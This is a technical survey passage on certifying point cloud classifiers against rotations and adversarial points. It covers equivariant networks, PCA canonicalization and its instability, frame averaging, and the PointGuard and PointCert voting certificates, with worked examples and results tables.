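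A proven upper limit on the error can certify a label, but an average error cannot, however small it is. If no rotation can change any class score by more than e, then every cloud on which the top class leads by more than 2e is certified. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) uses a relative error that doesn't change when the weights or inputs are rescaled. To certify a label, an upper limit on the error has to hold for the complete network's scores and for every rotation.

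### Accuracy and cost against training on rotated data

Litany and colleagues compared both approaches on ModelNet40. The columns give the rotations in training and testing, as in the previous section.

| Network | z/z | z/SO(3) | SO(3)/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 19.6% | 74.7% |
| PointNet with Vector Neurons | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| DGCNN | 90.3% | 33.8% | 88.6% |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.2% |

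Making features rotate with the input lowers accuracy on upright objects by 8.4 percentage points for PointNet but only 0.8 for DGCNN. The best result, 90.2%, is close to that of networks with invariant features.

Training on rotated data comes closer to matching built-in equivariance than the previous section's table suggests. That table gave DGCNN 81.1% after training on general rotations, but Litany and colleagues got 88.6%, which reduces the advantage of built-in equivariance from about nine points to 1.6. Some of the remaining gap may be chance, because the Vector Neuron version of DGCNN scored 89.5% after one kind of training and 90.2% after the other, even though rotating the training objects should make no difference to an exactly invariant network. EPN also leads KPConv, an ordinary network with similar filters, by 1.6 points (88.3% against 86.7%) when both are trained on rotated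 data.

These figures are also certified accuracies if the network is exactly equivariant. The ordinary DGCNN was tested with one random rotation per object, so its 88.6% is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst rotation.

A network whose features are proven to rotate exactly with the input may not behave that way in code. One variant of the Vector Neuron PointNet scored 78.0% under z-rotations and 77.8% under general ones. If Litany and colleagues used the same trained network for both tests, at least three of the 2,468 objects changed between right and wrong. Ties between neighbours or numerical rounding could explain this. Litany and colleagues also list a Tensor Field Network that fell from 88.5% to 85.3%, a drop far too large for rounding to explain. Some step outside the proof, such as the choice of points, probably depended on the orientation.

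The exact designs vary widely in how much computation they need. Vector Neuron networks have a third as many channels as their ordinary counterparts, with three coordinates in each, and need at most about 2/9 of the parameters. Each weight acts on three coordinates, so the linear layers need about 2/3 of the multiplications. Separating the linear layer from the activation raised the accuracy of DGCNN under unseen rotations to 90.7%, but doubled the depth and made training take at least 1.5 times as long.

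Spherical harmonics take more computation. Fuchs and colleagues had to write a faster implementation, which made their ScanObjectNN network about 22 times faster, and they still used only 128 points per object. Thomas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are also inefficient, because they need separate filters to recognise a pattern in different orientations, and in 3D the number of filters grows with the cube of the angular resolution. Going from 20° steps to 10° steps would take eight times as many filters.

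Discarding orientation can reduce accuracy more on real scans, where objects usually stand upright. With 128 points, the SE(3)-Transformer reached 72.8% on the version of ScanObjectNN without background points. When Fuchs and colleagues also gave it each point's height as an invariant number, accuracy rose to 85.0%, close to the 86.2% of an ordinary DGCNN with 1,024 points. Height identifies the vertical direction, so the certificate then covers only z-rotations. When the training objects were tilted at random, the network learned to ignore the height, but this does not prove that it is invariant to all rotations. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) argues more generally that information about pose lets an equivariant network represent functions that it otherwise could not.

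### The debate about scale

Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as data and computing power grow, since a large network can learn the symmetry by itself. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biomolecules without an equivariant architecture. Several studies since 2024 have tested this expectation, but on physics and chemistry problems rather than point cloud classification.

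In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary and an equivariant transformer to predict how colliding rigid objects move. At every training budget they tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's. Its advantage was larger when there were few training examples, but training the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes on rotated copies of those examples removed the extra advantage.

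The curve fitted by Brehmer and colleagues implies that the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times the computation to halve its error, so it would need roughly that much more to match the equivariant one. This estimate counts idealised operations. They report that two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and that their equivariant code made poorer use of the hardware. Much of the advantage could therefore disappear when measured in hours. Their largest training run also used about a millionth of the computation used for the largest language models of the time.

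Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, make the stronger claim that the gap widens with scale. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The equivariant networks' error fell faster as computation grew, and fastest for those with higher-order features. This held when they measured computation in GPU-hours, which answers the main objection to the earlier study. A training penalty for violating the symmetry did not have the same benefit.

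Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared equivariant networks with a simpler ordinary network that passes messages between neighbouring atoms, because ordinary transformers became unstable when scaled up for this task. Supporters of learned symmetry usually have transformers in mind. The results are good evidence against the claim that scale always makes built-in symmetry unnecessary, but they don't show that equivariant networks beat the best ordinary ones.

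The small-data results apply to classifiers trained on ModelNet40, which has 9,843 training objects. Equivariance helps at this size, and training an ordinary network on rotated copies closes most of the gap in average accuracy but not the gap in what can be proved. For a proof to cover all rotations, an ordinary network needs an added procedure, such as a vote over random rotations or frame averaging, which evaluates the network in a few orientations computed from the object itself.

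## Aligning every object to a standard pose, and why this is unstable

An ordinary network gives the same answer for every rotation of an object if a separate step first rotates the object to a canonical pose, a standard orientation that depends only on its shape. The network can have any architecture, and it still receives full coordinates. The alignment step usually uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points spread most and least. The resulting certificate covers all rotations. But a few added points can change the pose, which changes the coordinates of every other point the network receives.

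### From the covariance matrix to a pose

The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean m from every point.
2. Compute the 3×3 covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (p − m)(p − m)ᵀ.
3. Find its eigenvectors, three perpendicular unit vectors v with Cv = λv. Each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along v. Sort the eigenvectors from largest to smallest variance and write them as the columns of a matrix E.
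4. Replace each point p by Eᵀ(p − m), which makes the eigenvectors the new coordinate axes, and classify the result.

If the object rotates by R, the mean becomes Rm and the covariance matrix becomes RCRᵀ. For every eigenvector v of C,

(RCRᵀ)(Rv) = RCv = λRv,

so Rv is an eigenvector of the new matrix with the same eigenvalue. When the three eigenvalues differ, each one determines its eigenvector up to sign. If a rule that doesn't depend on orientation also fixes the signs, E becomes RE. It then acts as a local reference frame for the whole object, so the coordinates Eᵀ(p − m) stay the same and the network receives exactly the same cloud as before.

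The signs need a rule because v and −v are both eigenvectors. Standard software may return either, and *A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) points out that the software's choice can change when the object turns. One rule picks the sign that makes the sum of ((p − m)·v)³ positive, so that v points towards the object's longer tail. This rule sets the signs of two axes, and the third follows because E must be a rotation, not a reflection. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) proves invariance when a similar asymmetry score determines the signs. These rules fail when the score is zero. For example, a chair's left and right halves mirror each other, so only irregularities in the sampled points decide the sign of its left-right axis.

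### Twenty-four possible poses

The three axes have eight possible sign combinations, four of which produce a mirror image instead of a rotation. The axes can also come in six orders, each with four sign combinations that give a rotation, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 poses. These poses differ from each other by the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself.

Invariance doesn't require all six orders, because sorting by variance works as long as the eigenvalues differ. Li, Fujiwara and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at Rotation-invariant Deep Point Cloud Analysis*, include them for the sake of accuracy. Two tables with slightly different proportions may have their longest axes in different directions, and sorting then gives them different poses. Li and colleagues compared the options using DGCNN on ModelNet40:

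| Poses used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1: sorted by variance, signs fixed | 87.2% |
| 4: sorted by variance | 89.5% |
| 8: sorted by variance, mirror images included | 89.2% |
| 6: signs fixed | 90.3% |
| 24: all orders and valid signs | 91.6% |
| The one of the 24 closest to the dataset's own alignment | 92.0% |
| The dataset's own alignment, without PCA | 92.9% |

The last two rows require knowledge of the object's true orientation, so they only show how much a better choice of pose could gain.

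To combine the 24 poses, Li and colleagues add a small network, the pose selector, which takes all of them together as input and outputs 24 weights that add up to 1. DGCNN then receives the weighted sum of the 24 clouds, point by point. This sum is generally not a rotated copy of the object. Equal weights would put every point at the origin, so the selector has to give some poses more weight than others. The selector contributes little to the accuracy. Without it, training on one random pose at a time and averaging the predictions for all 24 reached 91.3%.

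The certificate applies only to the version of the method that averages over all 24 possible starting poses, which takes more computation. The selector's output depends on the order in which it receives the poses, and that order depends on which pose the PCA software returns first. Averaging removes this dependence and gives the 91.6% accuracy. With a single starting pose, accuracy is 90.2%, and a rotated copy is not guaranteed to get the same label. *Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024) argues that blending poses does not completely remove the ambiguity and leaves the invariance approximate. This is a fair objection to the version with a single starting pose, but the full average is exactly invariant whenever the eigenvalues differ.

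On ScanObjectNN with background points, the full average reached 86.7%, above RIConv++ (85.6%) and slightly below DGCNN on scans aligned by hand (87.3%). So the noise, holes and clutter of ordinary scans do not seem to affect the poses much, but none of these scans contained points chosen by an attacker.

PCA aligns symmetric objects especially well. If an object has a mirror plane, its points come in pairs x + dn and x − dn, where n is the plane's normal and x lies in the plane. Li and colleagues show that n is always an eigenvector. PCA therefore levels desks and bathtubs, but it leaves staircases, whose shapes vary more, in arbitrary poses.

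### How ten points can turn a thousand

For example, a centred cloud of 1,000 points might have variances of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.30 along the three coordinate axes, which gives sums of squares of 1,000, 980 and 300. An attacker adds ten points along the second axis at distance 1.5 from the centre, five on each side. The mean doesn't change, but the second sum grows by 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 to 1,002.5. The second axis now has the largest variance, so sorting the axes by variance swaps the first two and turns the object by 90°.

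Pooling over all 24 poses undoes this swap, because both orders are in the set. The attacker can avoid that by placing the same ten points along the diagonal between the first two axes. They then add 11.25 to each of the two sums, and 11.25 to the sum of the products of the first two coordinates, which was 0. The eigenvectors turn by an angle φ with

tan 2φ = 2 × 11.25 / (1,011.25 − 991.25) = 1.125,

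so φ is about 24°. The 24 poses all turn by the same 24°, and since they differ from each other by at least 90°, none of them takes the place of an old one. The diagonal isn't even the worst direction. Ten points at 76° from the first axis turn the pose by 45°, and more than that would bring it closer to the next pose in the set.

The added points needn't look suspicious, because 1.5 standard deviations is well inside most objects. An attacker who can place points farther out needs fewer of them. A single point at distance 4.5 along the second axis is enough to swap the axes.

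The cause is the small difference between the first two variances. The Davis-Kahan theorem, from 1970, bounds the turn of an eigenvector in general. In one common form,

sin φ ≤ 2‖D‖ / gap,

where D is the change in the covariance matrix, ‖D‖ is the largest change in variance along any direction, and the gap is the distance from the eigenvector's eigenvalue to the nearest other one. The sums of squares can replace the variances here, because dividing a matrix by a number doesn't change its eigenvectors. For the example this gives 2 × 22.5/20 = 2.25. A sine never exceeds 1, so the theorem allows any turn. If the second variance were 0.50 instead of 0.98, the gap would be 500 and the same ten points could turn the first axis by at most 5.2°. On the diagonal they would turn it by 1.3°.

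Small gaps between eigenvalues are normal for some objects. A square table has the same variance in every horizontal direction, so in a sample of 1,000 points the two horizontal eigenvalues differ only by chance, typically by a few per cent. Sampling the same table again can turn its pose by any angle. This would be harmless for a round table, but a square table turned by 45° gives the network a different input.

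### Why no rule for the pose is continuous

Replacing PCA with another rule cannot eliminate every sudden turn for three-dimensional clouds of three or more numbered points, as Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. They require a canonical pose to be a rotated copy of the cloud and to be the same for all rotated copies of that cloud. Any rule that meets both requirements is discontinuous on the set of all these clouds, so there is some cloud where an arbitrarily small movement of the points makes the pose jump.

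Two points a and b in a plane show why. Fix the sum of their squared distances from the origin at 1, and let θ be the angle from a to b. Suppose a continuous rule exists, and watch the direction in which it places a while b circles once around the origin:

- If b is almost at the origin, its position hardly affects the cloud. The pose stays nearly constant, and so does the direction of a.
- If a is almost at the origin, the cloud is practically b alone, so the rule always places b in about the same direction. The angle between the points still has to run through a full circle, so the direction of a makes one complete turn.

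Gradually shortening a and lengthening b turns the first case into the second. The number of complete turns that a makes is always a whole number, so under a continuous rule it would stay the same along the way. But it changes from 0 to 1, so the rule can't be continuous. None of these clouds looks the same after a partial turn, so the failure is not limited to symmetric objects.

The theorem has two limits. First, classifiers ignore the order of the points, and Dym and colleagues leave open whether a continuous rule exists for unordered clouds. PCA is discontinuous in either case, as the swap of axes shows. Second, a jump in the pose need not change the label. For every discontinuous rule, there is some continuous network whose scores jump when it receives the aligned cloud, but the scores of a network trained on many orientations may hardly change.

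### Averaging over several poses

Frame averaging, which Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, replaces the single pose by a set. A frame F(P) is a set of rotations computed from the cloud P that turns with it, so that F(RP) contains RQ for every Q in F(P). The output is

(1/|F(P)|) Σ f(Q⁻¹P), summed over all Q in F(P).

A frame can range from one rotation, which gives a canonical pose, to all rotations, which gives the uniform vote over SO(3). The frame of four sorted PCA poses lies between these extremes. In *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat all frames as a form of canonicalization and use this view to design better canonicalizations for eigenvectors.

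Averaging over the four PCA poses makes the choice of signs irrelevant, but it doesn't prevent jumps when two variances are nearly equal. Dym and colleagues prove that for rotations in a plane, no frame with a limited number of equally weighted rotations preserves continuity. They conjecture the same for higher dimensions.

Weighting the poses unequally solves the problem. In three dimensions, every ordered pair of points defines a pose, with the first point on the first axis and the second in the plane of the first two axes. A pair's weight shrinks to zero as its pose becomes ill-defined, which happens when the first point approaches the centre or the two points line up with it. The weighted average is exactly invariant, and it is continuous if the network is. In the example with ten added points, pairs that include an added point would have only a few per cent of the total weight. The other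 pairs' poses wouldn't change, although the network's input would still include the ten extra points in each of them.

Weighted frames require n(n − 1) poses for a cloud of n points, or about a million network evaluations for 1,024 points. Sampling the poses reduces this number but makes the invariance approximate. Dym and colleagues tested weighted frames only for invariance to the order of the points, not to rotation, using handwritten digits as flat clouds of 100 points. Sorting the points by one coordinate gave 85.6% accuracy. Weighted frames gave about 88.5% with 25 samples per digit and about 75% with one.

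Continuity is also not enough for a certificate, because a continuous score can still change steeply. Dym and colleagues leave open how to limit its rate of change.

### Learning the pose

A network can also learn which pose suits the classifier. Kaba and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes it as simpler than designing a frame by hand for each symmetry. An equivariant network c computes a rotation c(P) from the cloud, and the classifier receives c(P)⁻¹P. If c is exactly equivariant, a rotation of the object cancels out, as with PCA. The guarantee depends only on c, so the classifier can be a large pretrained model. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) adds a training term that keeps the learned poses close to those in the original training data. *CP²* (2025)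 uses the same idea to produce prediction sets, which are lists of likely answers that include the correct one at a guaranteed rate, under changes of pose.

Learned rotations also jump. A typical c outputs vectors and makes them perpendicular by subtracting from each its component along the others. When two vectors are nearly parallel, almost nothing remains of the second, and a tiny change can reverse the direction of what remains. Dym and colleagues report such jumps in a trained point cloud pipeline.

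*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by choosing the pose that gives the highest classifier score. The chosen pose may still jump, but if the score is continuous, its maximum over all rotations is too. If changed points alter a class's score by at most e in every fixed pose, they also alter its maximum by at most e. Finding the maximum over all rotations is difficult in practice, and an incomplete search makes the invariance approximate.

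*LexiCan* (2026) counts these jumps on molecules. It deforms each molecule gradually in 600 steps, for 12 rotated copies, and records a jump when the canonical form moves by more than a tenth of the molecule's radius in one step. PCA jumped 17 times when ammonia was stretched. For methane it jumped 5,301 times in about 7,200 steps, presumably because methane's four hydrogen atoms spread equally in all directions and leave no gap between PCA's eigenvalues. The paper's new method had no jumps on either path. This is a clear improvement for small symmetric molecules, but testing a few smooth paths doesn't prove that the method is continuous everywhere.

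### The effect on attacks with a few points

Apart from rounding errors, none of this weakens the rotation certificate, because rotating the object leaves the gap unchanged. But an attacker who adds points can also do damage by changing the alignment. In the example, the perturbation size between the original and altered clouds is 10 before alignment. The 24° turn then moves nearly every point, so the perturbation size between the two clouds that reach the network is about 1,010. A certificate for ten points on the network alone therefore doesn't cover the network together with its alignment step.

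Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to measuring this sensitivity. They took networks trained without PCA, aligned 300 ModelNet40 objects from ten classes before feeding them in, and classified each object by comparing its features with those of aligned training objects. As expected, accuracy hardly depended on the rotation angle. The table gives accuracies with and without random noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to every coordinate.

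| Network | Clean, as given | Clean, aligned | Noisy, as given | Noisy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90% | 58% | 76% | 51% |
| DGCNN | 94% | 70% | 85% | 54% |
| PointMLP | 91% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Mean of five ordinary networks | 91.3% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 52.7% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that alignment makes ordinary networks more fragile to noise, because noise disturbs the eigenvectors. The averages don't support this very well. Noise lowers accuracy by 23.0 percentage points without alignment and 21.0 with it, so the aligned networks' lower accuracy on noisy objects mostly reflects their lower accuracy on clean ones. DGCNN fits the explanation better, losing 16 points with alignment and 9 without. Much of the drop on clean objects is probably because the networks had never seen aligned objects in training. Li and colleagues trained on aligned objects, and their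 DGCNN lost only 1.3 points.

Random noise is also a mild test of the axes' stability, because on average it adds the same variance in every direction, while an attacker can put all of the added variance where it turns the pose most. No published experiment appears to have attacked an aligned classifier with points chosen to turn the pose.

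## Voting certificates against added, deleted and modified points

Ten added points can turn an object's canonical pose by 24° and so change every coordinate that the classifier receives. Voting limits the effect of each point. The certifier takes many small sub-clouds from the cloud, the base classifier labels each one separately, and the most frequent label wins. An altered point affects only the sub-clouds that contain it, no matter how far it has moved, so a few altered points can change only a few votes. The winning label stays the same if its lead is too large for those votes to overturn.

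The proof holds for any base classifier because it covers the worst case, in which the attack switches the vote of every affected sub-cloud from the winner to the runner-up.

There are two such certificates. *PointGuard*, by Liu and colleagues, draws sub-clouds at random, so its certificate is probabilistic. *PointCert*, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), divides the cloud into groups by a fixed rule, so its certificate is deterministic.

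### PointGuard: random sub-clouds

PointGuard randomly draws k of the cloud's n points without replacement, and the base classifier labels the resulting sub-cloud. The exact vote covers all C(n, k) possible sub-clouds, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n.

An attack sorts the sub-clouds into three sets:

- Lost sub-clouds contain at least one point that the attacker deleted or modified, so they no longer exist.
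- Shared sub-clouds contain only untouched points. They exist before and after the attack, and the base classifier gives them the same label both times.
- New sub-clouds contain at least one point that the attacker added or modified.

If s points are untouched and the altered cloud has t points, the alteration removes C(n, k) − C(s, k) sub-clouds and adds C(t, k) − C(s, k) new ones. In the worst case, the winner loses a vote for every removed sub-cloud and the runner-up gains one for every new sub-cloud. The prediction cannot change if the winner's lead is larger than the sum of these two numbers. Liu and colleagues derive this condition from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which also gives the certified angle in randomized smoothing, but counting sub-clouds gives the same result here because they are all equally likely.

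Let L be the winner's vote share minus the runner-up's. Dividing the counts by C(n, k) gives one condition for each kind of attack with r points:

- Modification: L > 2 · (1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k))
- Addition: L > C(n+r, k)/C(n, k) − 1
- Deletion: L > 1 − C(n−r, k)/C(n, k)

With k = 2, a cloud of five points {a, b, c, d, e} has ten pairs. Suppose nine of them vote "chair" and one votes "table".

| Attack | Lost pairs | New pairs | Votes for chair, at least | Votes for table, at most |
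|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Delete a | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Add f | 0 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Move a to a′ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

No single deletion or addition can change the label, but moving one point could produce a tie. Modification is always the hardest case because it removes old votes and creates new ones. A cloud that passes the test for r modified points is therefore safe against every mix of additions, deletions and modifications with perturbation size r.

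Liu and colleagues use clouds of 2,048 points and k = 16. If an attacker modifies 30 points, a random sub-cloud avoids all of them with probability

(2018/2048) · (2017/2047) · … · (2003/2033) ≈ 0.789.

About 79% of the sub-clouds are untouched and 21% are lost, so the lead must exceed 2 × 0.211, or about 0.42. A vote of 72% to 28% meets this threshold, but 70% to 30% is too close. The lead must exceed 0.26 for 30 added points and 0.21 for 30 deleted points.

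A larger k makes the sub-clouds easier to recognise but more likely to contain an altered point. With k = 256, less than 2% of the sub-clouds would contain none of the 30 modified points, so no certificate would be possible.

PointGuard estimates the vote shares from 10,000 random sub-clouds, with confidence limits that hold for all classes simultaneously with a probability of 99.99%. It abstains if the lower limit for the top label is not above the upper limit for the second. It can also abstain after an attack that the certificate covers, because the certificate guarantees only the result of the exact vote. An attack at the certified limit can leave the right label with a lead too small to detect from 10,000 samples.

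### PointCert: groups that don't overlap

PointCert assigns every point to exactly one of m groups and labels each group once, so it does not need to estimate anything. To find a point's group, it joins the point's coordinates (and any colours) into one text string and applies the hash function MD5, which converts any text into a large number that looks random. The remainder after dividing this number by m is the group.

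A point's group must depend on that point alone, as it does with a hash, so that adding a point leaves the others in their groups. If the rule instead sorted the points from left to right and assigned them to groups in turn, the groups would be even in size, but adding one point at the left end would move every other point into the next group and could change all the votes.

Zhang and colleagues call the number of groups that one altered point can affect the impact factor, τ. An added point joins one group and a deleted point leaves one, so τ = 1. A modified point has new coordinates and hence a new hash, so it may leave one group and join another, and τ = 2. Each affected group can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certified perturbation size is therefore

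⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / (2τ)⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A mix of additions, deletions and modifications has τ = 2.

Suppose that m = 400 and the vote is 330 for "chair", 40 for "table" and 30 for other labels. The lead is 290.

- Added or deleted points: 290/2 = 145.
- Modified points: 290/4 = 72.5, so 72.

After 145 additions, "chair" and "table" could tie at 185 votes each. PointCert numbers the classes and breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered class, because a random choice would make the guarantee probabilistic again. If "chair" has the lower number, it wins the tie and the certificate covers 145 added points. Otherwise "chair" needs one more vote than "table", so the formula subtracts 1 from the lead and the certificate covers 144 added points. In both cases, the certificate covers 72 modified points.

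An attacker can come close to the worst case when placing points. MD5 is public, and changing the last digits of a coordinate moves a point to another group without visibly moving it in space, so an attacker can send each added point to a different group. Whether the base classifier then changes its answer on all of those groups is another matter. (The same sensitivity means that rotating the cloud reassigns nearly every point.)

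The groups should also be similar in size, because the base classifier is more likely to mislabel very small ones. When MD5 divides 10,000 points into 400 groups, the average group has 25 points and most have between 15 and 35. Zhang and colleagues compared MD5 with a hash based on the first four digits of the average coordinate, which produced less even groups and lower certified accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried making PointGuard deterministic by fixing its random numbers. The certified accuracy was low because the random sub-clouds overlap, and in the worst case a single added point ends up in all of them. The original PointGuard's guarantee relies on the attacker not knowing which sub-clouds will be drawn.

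### What "tight" means

Both papers prove that their certified perturbation size is tight. In the example above, 146 added points could turn the vote into 184 to 186. The original vote is consistent with a base classifier that switches from "chair" to "table" on the 146 groups those points change, so a certificate that uses only the votes can't cover 146 points. PointGuard's proof also constructs a base classifier that matches the vote shares, but for which the original label loses or ties once the attacker alters one more point than the certificate covers.

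The actual PointNet may be much more robust than this imaginary classifier, since many groups will probably keep their label when one of their 25 points is a stray. Liu and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the classifier to improve the certificate. For example, a certifier could try to prove for each group that no single added point changes its label, and count only the groups where the proof fails as votes at risk.

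Tightness also holds only for a given way of forming sub-clouds. PointCert proves that no larger number of point changes can be certified from the votes of its hashed groups, but this does not establish whether hashed groups are better than random ones.

### Teaching the base classifier to recognise fragments

A network trained on complete objects does poorly on 16 or 25 scattered points. The certificate stays valid, but the lead shrinks, so the certificate covers fewer points. Liu and colleagues therefore replace every object in a training batch with one random sub-cloud of it. This raises certified accuracy substantially.

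Zhang and colleagues compare three situations, with a company that trains the base classifier and a customer who uses it:

1. The company trains on complete clouds, and the customer applies PointCert to the result without any changes.
2. The company divides its training clouds into groups by the same hash and trains on the groups.
3. The company trains on complete clouds, and the customer places a point completion network in front of the classifier. This network receives a group and reconstructs the whole object, which the classifier then labels.

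Training on groups gave the highest certified accuracy, the completion network came second, and the unchanged classifier came last. The completion network is useful when the customer can't retrain the classifier, or can only send it queries.

A standard completion network learns to minimise the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each reconstructed point to the nearest real point plus the average distance in the other direction. A reconstruction can have a low Chamfer distance and still be misclassified, so Zhang and colleagues add the classifier's loss to the objective with a weight of 0.0005. As they increased this weight, certified accuracy first rose, then fell because the reconstructions stopped resembling the objects.

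Computing that loss requires access to the classifier's parameters. A customer without access can query the classifier, train a copy on its predictions and use the copy instead, which worked about as well. Starting from a completion network trained on eight ShapeNet classes and using more labelled objects both helped.

The proof is the same in all three situations, provided the completion network processes each group separately. If it processed the whole cloud at once, one altered point could influence every reconstruction.

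### Published results

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the base classifier, and on objects from the indoor-scan dataset ScanNet, with DGCNN. The table shows their ModelNet40 results. The required leads follow from the conditions above, assuming 2,048 points and k = 16. The last column gives the accuracy of DUP-Net under one deletion attack. DUP-Net is a defence that removes outlying points and then fills in the surface, but it has no proven robustness guarantee.

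| Attack | Lead required | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points deleted | 0.33 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 30 points modified | 0.42 | 69.7% | not reported |
| 100 points deleted | 0.55 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 points deleted | 0.71 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard does well in this comparison. Its figures are at most about four percentage points below DUP-Net's, and a stronger deletion attack could lower DUP-Net's figures but not PointGuard's, which are proven.

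The rows follow the order of the required lead because certified accuracy depends only on how many objects have a large enough lead. The row for 30 modified points therefore falls between those for 50 and 100 deleted points.

Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, dividing each cloud into 400 groups and using a PointNet trained on such groups. They gave half of the training set to the company and half to the customer, so the base classifier was trained on only half of the usual objects. PointCert certified 79% of the test objects against any 50 altered points, while PointGuard and randomized smoothing certified 0%.

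The experiments also included attacks on all the methods, adapted to how each one votes. For an undefended PointNet, adding or modifying one point in a cloud of 10,000 substantially reduced accuracy. The attack could place that point at any distance from the object. PointCert kept the highest accuracy under addition and modification, but PointGuard did better when the attack deleted thousands of points. This is because PointGuard still draws k points from those that remain, while PointCert's groups shrink to an average of 7.5 points after 7,000 deletions.

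### Why PointGuard scored zero

Zhang and colleagues ran PointGuard with k = 256, which guaranteed its result of zero at 50 modified points. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, so the condition for modified points requires more than half of the sub-clouds to be untouched. With 10,000 points, the untouched share is 50.9% after 26 modifications and 49.6% after 27. PointGuard therefore could not have certified any object against 27 or more modified points, even with a perfect base classifier.

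Neither paper lists such ceilings, but they follow from the formulas. The next table gives them for clouds of 10,000 points. PointCert's groups average 25 points, so the middle column shows PointGuard with sub-clouds of the same size.

| Largest number that can be certified | PointGuard, k = 256 | PointGuard, k = 25 | PointCert, m = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified points | 26 | 273 | 100 |
| Added points | 26 | 280 | 200 |
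| Deleted points | 227 | about 2,100 | 200 |

(The figures for deleted points assume that PointGuard labels 10,000 sub-clouds and all of them agree. With exact vote shares, a unanimous vote would survive any deletion that leaves at least k points.)

At equal sub-cloud size, PointGuard's ceiling for modified points is nearly three times PointCert's. It also needs a smaller lead. To certify 50 modified points, PointCert needs a lead of 200 votes out of 400, or 0.50, while PointGuard with k = 25 needs 0.24. The factor of about two comes from the way the sub-clouds are formed:

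- A modified point alters two of PointCert's groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins. In PointGuard it stands in for the old point, so the share of sub-clouds affected is only k/n, the equivalent of one group.
- An added point changes an existing group in PointCert, which can cost the winner a vote and give one to the runner-up. In PointGuard it creates new sub-clouds, and the old ones keep their votes.
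- A deleted point can make a PointCert group switch to the runner-up. In PointGuard the sub-clouds that contained it disappear, and the runner-up gains nothing.

Like Liu and colleagues in their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues wanted all methods to have similar accuracy without an attack, and they chose k = 256 for PointGuard because it achieved this. Their supplement also shows PointGuard with k = 32, 64 and 128. They report that a very small k tolerates more altered points but has much lower accuracy without an attack, which they attribute to the confidence limits that PointGuard has to compute from samples.

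That explanation is hard to accept. With 10,000 samples, the confidence limits reduce the measured lead by at most about 0.05, so they only make PointGuard abstain on objects whose vote is nearly tied. A group of 25 points chosen by MD5 is also practically a random sub-cloud, so a base classifier that labels such groups well should do at least as well on 32 random points. A difference in training seems more likely. PointCert's classifier trains on all 400 groups of every object, while PointGuard's trains on one random sub-cloud per object in each pass through the data and may need many more passes to learn as much.

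PointCert certified 79% of the objects against 50 arbitrary alterations, which requires a lead of at least 0.50 on each certified object. Random sub-clouds of 25 points should give roughly the same leads with the same base classifier, and PointGuard needs a lead of only 0.24, or 0.29 with the loss from sampling. With equally good training, PointGuard should therefore also certify about 79% of the objects, or slightly more.

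The figures that Liu and colleagues published for PointGuard two years earlier support the same conclusion. They certified 69.7% of the objects with a lead above 0.42. Sixteen random points look much the same whether they come from 2,048 points on a surface or from 10,000, so the leads should carry over to the denser clouds. In a cloud of 10,000 points, a lead of 0.42 certifies the object against 146 modified points, well above PointCert's ceiling of 100. A lead of 0.33, which 73.4% of the objects had, certifies against 111. On this estimate, PointCert with 400 groups is ahead at 50 modified points, with 79% of objects certified against somewhat over 73% for PointGuard. PointGuard is far ahead at 100, where PointCert can certify only unanimous votes. The estimate is rough, and PointGuard had twice as many training objects.

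Randomized smoothing scored zero for a similar reason. Both papers let a modified point move across the whole space, a distance of up to 3.46 for ModelNet40. With the noise that Liu and colleagues used, which had a standard deviation of 0.5, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a total displacement of only about 1.5, too little to cover one modified point. Covering 30 modified points would take noise with a standard deviation more than six times the object's radius. Coordinate noise is unsuited to an attacker who can put a point anywhere, which is clear from these figures without the experiments.

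### What a fair comparison would need

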